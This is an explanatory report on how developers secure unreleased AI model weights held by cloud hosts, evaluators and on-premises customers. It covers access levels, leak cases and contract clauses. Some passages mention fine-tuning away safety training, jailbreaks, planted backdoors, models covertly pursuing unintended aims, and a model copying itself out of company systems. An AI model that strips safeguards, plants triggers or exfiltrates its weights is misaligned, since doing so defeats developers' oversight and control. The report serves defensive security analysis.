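# Inspection or contract: how to secure unreleased AI model weights held by outside parties

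## Who outside the developer holds unreleased weights, and what can go wrong?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large language model consists of a fairly short program, which sets the order of the arithmetic, and a very large set of weights, which determine the result. Training can take months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish these files for anyone to download. Others keep them and sell use of the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Unreleased weights are those the developer has not offered for public download, even if the public can use the model through an app or API.

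Outside parties may hold a model's weights even when the developer has not released them. Cloud companies own many of the machines that models run on, safety testers want to look inside the models, and some customers want a copy on their own premises. Any of them could lose control of the weights, so the developer needs assurance, meaning reason to believe that an outside party's security is what that party claims. Contractual assurance relies on promises, liability and documents that the outside party supplies. Inspection-based assurance relies on someone else examining and testing that party's systems, premises and staff practice. Other industries that share secrets with suppliers have faced this choice for much longer than AI developers have.

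### Why nobody can recall a copy

While people use a model through an API, its developer can close accounts, log requests, filter answers and correct a fault for every user at once. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy, which runs without contacting it. It may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. In 2023, LLaMA, a model that Meta had sent to approved researchers, ended up on a file-sharing network. Every copy downloaded from such a network works as well as the developer's own. A court can order one person to delete the file, but it has no way to find everyone who has it.

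A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train it further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a 2023 experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B this way.

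### Who the holders are, and what they need

Here, a holder is an outside party that has a copy of the weights or runs the machines that store them.

Cloud hosts are the clearest example of outside parties that hold unreleased weights. A model has to be in a machine's memory to answer a request, so a developer that rents computing from a cloud company, or sells its model through the company's platform, puts the weights on hardware the company owns. The host's staff don't need to read the weights, but administrators who control a machine can often copy what is on it. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running software in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator should be unable to read.

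Some customers, such as a bank or a ministry that is not allowed to send its data outside its own network, run the model on their own machines. They need the whole weights file, the software to run it, and the ability to operate without a connection to the developer. These customers want to be disconnected, but this leaves the developer with very little view of what happens to the file.

Government institutes test models for dangers to national security. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements. The institutes want to try a model with its safeguards on and off, and to know how the safeguards work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026)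 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs, along with a list of known weaknesses. Developers can provide all of this without sending the institutes the weights.

External evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test a model's capabilities or safety. They include METR, a non-profit that measures how much substantial work AI systems can do alone, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. Developers give them access to gain credibility. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to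 outsiders, who publish their conclusions. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, including access to a model's internal components where appropriate.

Far more is public about evaluators than about the cloud hosts and customers that hold weights. Developers seldom disclose which of a host's administrators could access the weights, or how many customers run private copies. Much of what follows is therefore based on evaluators and applies only partly to hosts and customers.

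### Three levels of access

Evaluators need some ability to interact with the model, but they rarely need the weights file itself. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into three levels, each combining a depth of access to the model, an amount of background information, and a length of time.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model before release, including versions saved during training and versions that do not refuse; read its reasoning; switch its filters on and off | Exposes obvious dangers and helps to tell a refusal from an inability |
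| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data, adjust how it picks words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them | Gives steadier measurements and a more reliable upper bound on what the model can do |
| AL3, white-box | Also read and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune it towards any objective the evaluator specifies | Can reveal behaviour that no amount of prompting brings out |

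Grey-box access makes rare behavior easier to measure than black-box access does. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions may have to ask tens of thousands of times to notice, while one who can see the probability of each word can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Fine-tuning also helps, because a model that has learned to withhold harmful knowledge may reveal it after a little more training.

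White-box access lets an evaluator see a model's activations, which are the numbers passing through the network as it works on an input, and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if those numbers changed slightly. The evaluator can use both to manipulate the model's internals. The evidence that evaluators find more this way comes from openly downloadable models, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, so the value of this access for closed frontier models is a reasonable inference.

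Charnock and colleagues' white-box level does not include a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues borrow the scheme but add weights to the list, a change that is easy to miss and matters a good deal for security. Charnock and colleagues have in mind either an API that lets the evaluator inspect the model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or a visit to the developer's site. Neither arrangement is fully secure. They cite research showing that outsiders can infer a model's size from its word probabilities, and they warn that access to activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct some of the weights. But reconstructing a few parameters is slow, while copying the file quickly gives someone all of them.

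### What evaluators have received

Most outside evaluators have had black-box access. Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that evaluators rarely, if ever, see model internals, training data or even a model's chain of thought, the text it produces before it answers. Charnock and colleagues wrote in the same month that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, although they relied on public information and say that actual practice may differ. They take at least 20 business days as the standard for every level of access, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version, shortly before release.

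METR's access widened during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists model architecture among the things METR still cannot access, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, a shorter version of the story, mentions certain architecture details only as something Anthropic may redact from METR's publications. Anyone who has the weights file can work out much of the architecture from it, so if Reuters is right, METR very probably cannot access the weights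 either.

OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "model checkpoints" among other internal resources. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights from some point in training, so the phrase could mean handing over files. The terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* suggest narrower access, at least for METR, which may sample from the checkpoints, meaning it can put questions to them. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, which comes closest to white-box access, though their main audience is OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a heading for a secure, on-site environment. Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices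 in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

None of these accounts describes an evaluator leaving with a copy of a frontier model's weights. That is weak evidence that none has, since such an arrangement would probably be confidential. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* describes a contract, seen by the agency, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Judging by what is public, most external evaluators do not hold weights, so a developer worried about stray copies today has more reason to look at its cloud hosts and at any customers running the model themselves. Evaluators would also hold weights if white-box testing became routine and developers chose to send them the files.

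### What can go wrong

Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed public account of the dangers. They consulted 39 people, including staff of AI developers, through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists then reviewed drafts. Google supported the project, though Hurel and colleagues state that the views are not necessarily Google's. Funding from a developer does not discredit the result, but developers have an interest in how risky outside access looks. The study covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government regulators, and Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats are hypothetical.

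Their taxonomy has seven risks. Model theft means that an adversary gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training an imitation on the model's answers. In capability reconstruction, the adversary learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation is tampering with the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger, and it affects every later user. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets round the safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure is a leak caused by a mistake, such as a wrongly configured storage folder. Credential compromise is the theft of a legitimate user's login, and access persistence is access that continues after its authorised period. They also list weaponisation, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome.

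The Access–Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. Four of its eight rows matter most for weights:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Altering its internals | Access to the computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |
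| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |

A "High" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely, and the paper calls its ratings indicative. Someone who can read the weights can copy them or leave them in the wrong folder, while someone who can alter them can plant a backdoor or strip out the safety training. The paper identifies the ability to alter weights as the riskiest access overall.

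The matrix, though, doesn't separate holders in the strict sense from evaluators with less access. One row covers every kind of reading, from a few activations seen through the developer's interface to the complete weights, so an evaluator who sees only a few activations gets the same "high" for theft as one with the whole file on its own disk. The same row marks access persistence as not applicable, which is defensible where the developer can switch off access. But persistence is the central problem when the holder has a copy, because the copy keeps working after the contract ends. In the infrastructure column, Hurel and colleagues rated evaluators who gain some access to a developer's servers. A cloud host that owns the servers surely deserves more than the "medium" they gave for theft.

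Some risk remains even when the weights stay with the developer. According to the Reuters report on the contract talks, developers feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary knowledge to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. In RUSI's terms, such a transfer of knowledge is capability reconstruction, and no control on files prevents it.

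### A ladder of assurance

Suppose an evaluator receives a copy of the weights and agrees to delete it when the work is done. How could the developer confirm the deletion? The possible methods can be ordered so that each relies less on the evaluator's word than the one before.

The lowest level of assurance is a contract clause that obliges the holder to delete the file. The developer relies only on the holder's reputation and its fear of a lawsuit. The next level is self-attestation, in which the holder later signs a statement that it has deleted the file. Because this is a claim about a fact, a false one is easier to punish, but nobody has checked it. Above that is outside document review, in which an assessor reads the holder's policies, deletion records and security certificates. The assessor may notice contradictory records or a missing backup policy, but sees only papers that the holder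 chose to supply.

In an inspection, the assessor examines the systems and premises directly by searching the storage, trying to break in and asking staff what they do in practice. This can uncover a forgotten backup that no document mentions, but it can miss a copy on a laptop that is off-site at the time. Technical verification, the top level, relies on evidence from the equipment. In remote attestation, for example, a chip produces a cryptographic report on the software a machine is running, and the developer sends the key that unlocks the weights only if the report shows the expected software. The holder then never has a readable copy to delete, provided that the chip and its maker can be trusted. Inspection is still needed, because the report covers only one machine and does not show who enters the building or which employee has taken a bribe.

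Contract and inspection therefore overlap. A developer has no general right to enter another company's offices or probe its network, and doing so uninvited could be a crime. Its inspector usually enters under an audit right, a contract clause that lets the developer, or an assessor it accepts, examine the holder. Hurel and colleagues list a mandatory security assessment of an evaluator, done before it gets access, as a contractual control. A developer can also make an inspection the condition of signing anything, and then it needs only the holder's consent. The contract matters again after the inspection, because an inspector who finds an unlocked server room can only report it. Unless the holder has agreed to fix such faults by a deadline or lose its access, the developer has to rely on whatever bargaining power it has.

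## What does a contract do to protect weights, and where does it fail?

A contract cannot stop someone from copying a file, but it sets out what the holder may do with the weights and the possible consequences of carelessness, and it gives the developer someone to sue after a leak. Developers also need a signed contract because, without one, they may lose trade secret protection for the weights.

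### Why secrecy law expects a contract

Patent law doesn't help a developer that wants to hide its weights, because an inventor has to publish what a patent covers. Copyright might cover weights, but lawyers disagree about whether it applies to numbers produced by a training program. Trade-secret law fits better. It protects almost any information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner has tried to keep it secret. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) requires that the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, has nearly the same test.

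Giving the weights to an outsider who hasn't promised to keep them secret would be hard to describe as a reasonable measure to protect them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a pesticide maker had submitted to a federal agency, the US Supreme Court said that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right in it. So a developer that sends weights to an evaluator without a confidentiality agreement endangers its claim against everyone, including a thief who later breaks into the evaluator's network. An agreement preserves that claim even if the evaluator never rereads it.

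Courts look at what the owner did as well as what it wrote down. If a contract requires encryption but the developer goes three years without asking whether the evaluator encrypts anything, a defendant could argue that the measure existed only on paper. It is hard to predict how a judge would respond, since courts have rarely had to decide what protection is reasonable for model weights, but the risk of this argument gives developers a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to check on holders.

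Trade-secret rights also weaken quickly once a file is public. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order barring Andrew Bunner from posting a program for unscrambling DVDs, because the method had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A developer whose weights had spread that widely could still claim damages from whoever leaked them, but it would struggle to stop strangers from using their copies.

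### What the clauses do

Most contracts for access to weights are private, but Mistral AI, a French developer that gives some models away and sells others, has published one. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) apply to customers who run its models through a cloud company or a reseller, and include a section for customers with access to the weights. The RUSI report is a useful comparison because it lists the contractual controls that Hurel and colleagues think developers and evaluators should agree on.

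**Permitted use.** Mistral lets customers use its models inside their business and build them into their own products. It forbids them to reverse-engineer the models, extract anything except the models' outputs, test the models for security flaws or get round their moderation. Those bans suit a customer such as a bank, but an external evaluator couldn't work under them, because getting round the moderation is often the job. An evaluator's contract has to allow dangerous work but limit its purpose, place and duration. Hurel and colleagues propose expiry dates for access, a ban on logging answers in a way that would help someone train an imitation of the model, and protection from liability for research done in good faith. If that protection covers anything done for research, it may also cover a researcher who takes the weights home to finish an experiment, so it needs careful drafting.

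**Staff and subcontractors.** A strict contract names the people who may handle the weights, so a login by anyone else is itself a breach, and the holder has to take departing employees off the list. Mistral's contract names nobody and lets a customer share confidential information with any director, employee or consultant who needs it, provided that each has signed confidentiality terms at least as strict as Mistral's. At a large company that could be hundreds of people, and Mistral gets neither a list of them nor a veto over the consultants. Consultants may also bring computers unknown to the developer. The developer has no contract with them, so if a consultant's laptop leaks the weights, the developer's contract claim is against the customer, which then has to pursue the consultant. Hurel and colleagues put the screening of evaluators' staff among their procedural controls, and their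 contractual controls don't mention subcontractors.

**Security standard.** Mistral's customers must protect the weights at least as well as they protect their own information of similar sensitivity, so a careless customer can comply by being equally careless with Mistral's file. A separate confidentiality section requires at least the care a reasonable person would take, but the parties would probably only find out what that means by arguing about it after a leak. A developer can instead list specific requirements: encrypted storage, hardware login keys, no copies on portable devices, logs kept for a year. A holder who misses one has breached the contract even if nothing has leaked, so the developer can act early. But a list goes out of date, and a holder can falsely claim to meet it, as some American defence contractors have done when scoring their own security. Hurel and colleagues want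 developers and evaluators to write a joint standard, and they found no international one when they wrote.

**Breach notice.** After any unauthorised access or disclosure, a Mistral customer must immediately email the company the time, nature and impact of the incident, the model affected, and the measures it has taken or proposes to take. A quick report may let the developer get a link removed before many people have copied the file. But a holder can report only a theft it has noticed, and one that keeps no logs may not notice. A holder that does notice has a reason to hesitate, because the email will be the first piece of evidence against it. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing to claim less from a holder that reports within a day, but Mistral's terms contain no such provision.

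**Deletion certificate.** When the contract ends, a customer has seven days to destroy its copies, including any versions it has customised, and to certify that it has done so. If the customer knowingly gives a false certificate, the developer may be able to claim fraud as well as breach of contract. The wording covers copies on the customer's own infrastructure, which arguably leaves out a copy on a consultant's server, though the duty of confidentiality would still apply to that copy.

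**Damages.** Mistral limits its own liability to a year's fees but leaves the customer's liability unlimited for breaking the licence or the confidentiality terms. Even with unlimited liability, a developer would have to prove its loss in court, and the harm from a rival that never admits to using the file is hard to quantify. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce one they regard as a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss. Mistral can also suspend a customer's access, but this has little effect on a customer that has the weights on its own machines.

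Mistral may audit a customer once a year, and for one year after the contract ends, so it can check whether a deletion certificate was true. It must hire an outside company with no competing interest, and the customer must open its premises and computer systems. Three limits make the audit less useful for security. It covers only customers who run the models on their own machines and bought through a reseller. Mistral must give 30 business days' notice, about six weeks, which gives a customer time to fix or hide problems. And the stated purpose is to check compliance with the licence and the deletion duty, with no mention of the clause about protecting the weights. A later sentence gives the auditor access to assess compliance with the whole agreement, so a lawyer could argue for a wider reading. But the remedies suggest that Mistral meant the audit to catch customers who use more than they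 bought, as software companies do. It can charge for unauthorised use, order the destruction of unauthorised copies, and make a customer in breach pay for the audit.

Hurel and colleagues recommend a security assessment before access, but Mistral's terms do not require one. The assessment is the only item on the researchers' list of contractual measures that requires anyone to examine the evaluator's security, and it takes place once. The list also does not cover model manipulation, so a developer that lets an evaluator modify a model would have to write its own clause requiring, for example, that no altered copy ever return to the developer's systems.

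### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights under a noncommercial research licence. Meta said it granted access case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. The software company Wind River hosts a copy of Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which may differ from the one researchers accepted. In this version, a researcher could agree by clicking a button. Researchers could not use the model for commercial, military or surveillance purposes, and could not transfer the licence. Any breach ended the licence automatically.

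Meta's licence has no confidentiality clause, security standard, audit right, or duty to report a leak or delete the files, and the word "weights" never appears. It allowed researchers to distribute the software for noncommercial research, provided they attached the licence to any copies. A researcher who passed the files to a colleague with the licence attached might reasonably have thought that Meta allowed it. Uploading them publicly is harder to defend, but the licence would be weak evidence for a developer trying to prove in court that it had taken reasonable measures to keep a secret.

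About a week after the announcement, according to CyberScoop, a link to the model appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the file spread. How the uploader got it is not publicly known. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a statement in which Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, so the uploader could have been an approved researcher, someone who had lied on the form, or a friend of either. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a personal identifier in the files, which Meta could trace, but Meta doesn't appear to have confirmed this or named a culprit. Hurel and colleagues class the case as accidental exposure. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because somebody shared the file on purpose. The security training and joint standards they recommend against accidents would not have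 changed that person's mind.

Meta responded to the leak with copyright claims. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a repository that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub applied the request to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total. A contract binds only the parties to it, and most of the people running those repositories had presumably never signed Meta's licence, so Meta had little choice about the kind of claim. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, received a similar request, which a member of its staff, osanseviero, made public in *Legal issue(s)*. The takedowns made LLaMA a little harder to find, but in August 2026 a Hugging Face page, *llama-7b*, still offered the weights of the smallest version, with a note asking people to use them only if they had Meta's approval and had lost their own copy.

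In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and why it hadn't let them use the model through an API or in Meta's own protected environment (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections the company had built in.

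The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence about contracts in general than its fame suggests, because the licence barely tried to prevent a leak and Meta may not have minded one very much. Meta stood by its approach at the time, and by June, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, it was working on a successor that businesses could use. A developer that wanted to keep its model closed would have written a stricter contract and pursued the leaker harder.

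### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day. People who tried it found that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on at least one test. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", VentureBeat reported. The employee had leaked a quantised copy, with its weights rounded so that it could run on smaller computers. Mistral had built the model, an older one, on Meta's Llama 2 so that a few selected customers could start work quickly.

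The customer's contract isn't public, and we can't infer what it said from Mistral's 2026 terms, because Mistral may have written those partly in response to this leak. Mensch said that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", which may mean that the terms were loose, or at least that Mistral was relaxed about them. He also said that the copy carried a watermark, which Mistral may have used to identify the customer, although he didn't say how the company traced the leak.

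Mistral knew which customer was responsible, and apparently which employee, so it was far better placed than Meta to enforce its contract. No public account describes a lawsuit, a payment or a cancelled account, though any private settlement would probably be confidential. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to have the model removed. A young company that sues an early customer over an outdated model risks frightening its other customers, and the leak also brought Mistral a great deal of friendly publicity. If holders expect a developer not to sue for reasons like these, its right to damages won't deter them.

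The Miqu leak also shows a weakness that tougher enforcement would not remove. The customer signed the contract, but one of its employees leaked the model. The threat of ruin would have given the customer good reason to restrict access to the file, but the employee may never have read the contract and seems to have acted out of enthusiasm. A clause naming the staff with access, and a separate mark in each person's copy, would have applied more directly to the employee.

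Neither leak involved a break-in, as far as anyone knows, and both developers were unusually comfortable sharing models. Leaks like these become public because the leaker wants people to have the file. A spy who copies weights from a holder wants to keep the copy secret, so the public record probably overstates the share of leaks that come from enthusiasts.

### Facebook's deletion certificates

The best-known failure of a deletion certificate involved personal data rather than weights. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this might have affected 87 million people. Kogan broke Facebook's rules by passing part of the data to the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The *Guardian* reported this in December 2015.

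Facebook removed the quiz and demanded that everyone with the data delete it and certify that they had. In written testimony to Congress in April 2018, Zuckerberg said that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had both provided the certificates, and that Facebook had learned from journalists a month earlier that Cambridge Analytica might not have deleted the data. The *New York Times* reported that it had seen a set of the raw data. Facebook then sent forensic auditors from Stroz Friedberg to Cambridge Analytica's London office with the company's consent, a step it could have tried in 2015. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked the auditors to leave so that it could carry out its own search under a warrant.

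The regulator fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018 and criticised it for not doing enough, after discovering the misuse, to make sure that those who still held the data took adequate and timely steps, including deletion. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission complaint that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it knew the data already had been. The certificates did little to reduce Facebook's uncertainty, because it could not tell a true certificate from a false one, and for over two years it had no pressing reason to check.

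The Facebook case is an imperfect comparison for weights. Facebook had to supervise an enormous number of app developers, while an AI developer might send weights to five organisations and could visit all of them. Facebook also suffered relatively little direct harm from a surviving copy, at least until the scandal broke, because the data was about other people. An AI developer would be losing its own asset, so it should be more motivated to check for surviving copies. Inspection would have had limits in Facebook's case too, since data that had passed through several hands could have been on machines that no auditor knew about.

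The US Federal Trade Commission still relied on certificates when it settled its own case against Facebook for $5 billion in July 2019. The settlement required Facebook to cut off app developers that fail to certify that they follow its rules. This makes some sense with so many developers, since certificates are easy to collect. But the Facebook case is a warning against treating a certificate as evidence that the file is gone.

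### When the holder cannot pay

A holder that leaks weights can pay only what it has. This limits what a developer can recover even if it does everything that Mistral and Meta left undone, and has unlimited liability in the contract, a traced leak, a lawyer willing to sue and a court that awards the full loss. Lawyers call a person or company with too little money to pay a court award "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell analyzed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

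Shavell examined how a party that could not pay for all the harm it might cause behaves before anything goes wrong. A company with $20 million loses everything it owns whether the award is $20 million or $200 million. Even without bad intentions, a company that compares costs will therefore spend less on preventing the larger harm than the harm warrants, and it may take on risky work that a richer company would refuse. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since much of the cover would pay for losses that it would never have had to bear.

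The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator holds a copy of a model, and a leak would cost the developer $200 million. With its present security, the evaluator has a 5% chance of leaking the weights during the contract. Better security would cost it $1.5 million and cut the chance to 1%. Investigators trace half of all leaks to their source. The evaluator has $20 million.

For the two companies together, the spending is plainly worthwhile. It removes a 4% chance of losing $200 million, an expected saving of $8 million. The evaluator sees something else. The liability it avoids by spending the money is

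(p₀ − p₁) × t × min(D, A)

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a leak without and with better security, t is the chance that someone traces the leak, D is the damage and A is what the evaluator owns. That comes to 0.04 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $0.4 million. It would be paying $1.5 million to avoid $0.4 million, so it doesn't invest.

Now let the developer inspect. There is a 50% chance of an inspection during the contract, an inspector notices poor security 80% of the time, and an evaluator caught with it loses $5 million in fees and future work. Poor security now carries a further expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × $5 million, which is $2 million. Together with the liability this makes $2.4 million, more than the $1.5 million that better security costs, so the evaluator invests. Changing the assumptions shows which ones matter:

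| Situation | Expected loss avoided by investing | Does the evaluator invest at $1.5m? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only, half of leaks traced | $0.4m | No |
| Liability only, every leak traced | $0.8m | No |
| Liability only, evaluator has $100m | $2.0m | Yes |
| Liability plus a 50% chance of inspection | $2.4m | Yes |
| Liability plus a 20% chance of inspection | $1.2m | No |

Marking each copy would not be enough to make this evaluator careful, because even perfect tracing only doubles the deterrent. Without inspection, the evaluator would need at least $75 million to lose. The break-even point with inspection is a chance of about 28%.

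Inspection has this effect because it penalizes weak security, which is present every day, while damages apply only after a leak, which will probably never happen. An evaluator that doesn't invest has a 2.5% chance of losing $20 million in court and a 40% chance of losing $5 million after an inspection. The smaller penalty therefore creates most of the incentive to invest, as long as the contract lets the developer impose it.

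Shavell also showed that the problem is milder when a party is liable only if it was careless. An evaluator with good security would then owe nothing even if the weights leaked, so investing in security would remove its whole 5% risk of liability. In the example, this raises the liability avoided from $0.4 million to $0.5 million, which is still less than the $1.5 million that the security costs. The developer could offer to pay the $1.5 million itself, and with $8 million at stake it should be willing to. But it would then want to know whether the evaluator had spent the money on security, and a signed statement saying it had would have the same weakness as a deletion certificate.

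### What the calculation leaves out

The formula probably makes liability look weaker than it is. An evaluator depends on the trust of a few developers, and a leak traced to it could end its business even if nobody sued. The formula should count that loss alongside the evaluator's cash. An organisation with $20 million in the bank and $60 million of future work has $80 million at stake, more than the $75 million the example requires. Its directors may also care about the harm a leak would do to others, which is a common reason for going into safety testing. Inability to pay is less of a problem with a large cloud company, which can pay an enormous award, although it can also refuse to sign a contract that exposes it to one.

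Other omissions point the opposite way. The example keeps the chance of tracing a leak fixed, but good security includes good logs, which help investigators trace a leak to the holder that kept them. If better security raised that chance from 50% to 90%, the evaluator's expected liability would fall from $0.5 million to $0.18 million, so the benefit of investing would be $0.32 million instead of $0.4 million. A contract can correct for this by making missing logs a breach in itself. The example also treats the holder as a single decision-maker, but the customer in the Miqu case was not one.

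The inspection half is generous too, because it assumes that an inspector never faults a secure evaluator and that the developer will withdraw work from an insecure one, even with a product launch waiting on the results. It also ignores the cost of inspections. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), argued that rules applied in advance work better than lawsuits when the people who cause harm can't pay for it or are likely to escape being sued, and both conditions apply here. He also pointed out that people often know their own risks better than a regulator does, so an inspector working from a checklist might require an evaluator to spend $1.5 million on the wrong security.

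The example's largest omission is honest error. Its evaluator knows that its chance of a leak is 5% and accepts it. A real evaluator may believe that its chance is 1% because nobody has noticed that a storage folder is open to the internet. Raising the penalty would not change that evaluator's behavior, because it doesn't expect to be penalized, and it would sign a false statement about its security in good faith. An inspector who finds the folder can have it closed that afternoon. This benefit comes from information rather than deterrence, so the $2.4 million does not include it.

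## What do current laws and company policies require of those who hold weights?

Laws and codes that mention model weights mostly put the duty to protect them on the company that trained the model. An evaluator, cloud host or customer with a copy owes the developer whatever its contract requires, and seldom has weight-specific duties to anyone else. But a developer can't protect its weights if a holder is careless with them, so the rules affect holders indirectly. How much security the rules add depends on whether they require someone to examine the holder's systems or only require the developer to write a description.

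### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give each model, and the physical infrastructure behind it, adequate cybersecurity protection. The Code of Practice, written by independent experts, explains in more detail what "adequate" means, and the European Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance. Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The rules took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, for example by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

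The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one the public can already download, so a customer may still be running a two-year-old model under a strict contract after the Code has stopped covering it.

Each signatory chooses a Security Goal, which lists the attackers its defences should withstand. The list must include "non-state external threats" and "insider threats". Non-state external threats are operations by a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, and who already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. Insider threats are hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to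 the organisation's sensitive resources, as well as accidental leaks. Insiders can include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. Signatories must add any other attackers they expect, so each decides for itself whether to plan for a foreign intelligence service.

This definition of an insider is based on access and does not mention the person's employer. Read literally, it includes a cloud company administrator who can access the weights and a researcher at an evaluator who leaves them in an open folder. But most of its examples are the developer's own staff, so a developer could argue for a narrower reading. A similar ambiguity in Anthropic's policy caused a public dispute in 2025.

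An appendix lists security measures, most of them for unreleased weights. A signatory may replace any of them with something that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the change.

| Danger | Listed measure | Document or check? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer loses track of a copy | Keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights | Document |
| Someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device | Control access on every device that stores them, with an automatic alert | Technical control |
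| Theft from storage or in transit | Encrypt the weights and keep the keys in a security chip | Technical control |
| Theft while the model is running | Use confidential computing with remote attestation, "as appropriate" | Check, by machine |
| Strangers in the data centre | Admit only the staff required, and inspect regularly for unauthorised people and devices | Check |
| Too many people or programs with access | Authorise each one, and review access at least every six months | Document, then check |
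| A hostile insider | Run background checks on employees and contractors, and test staff integrity | Check |
| Weaknesses nobody has noticed | Hire people to attack the defences (red-teaming), and in some cases commission an independent review | Check |

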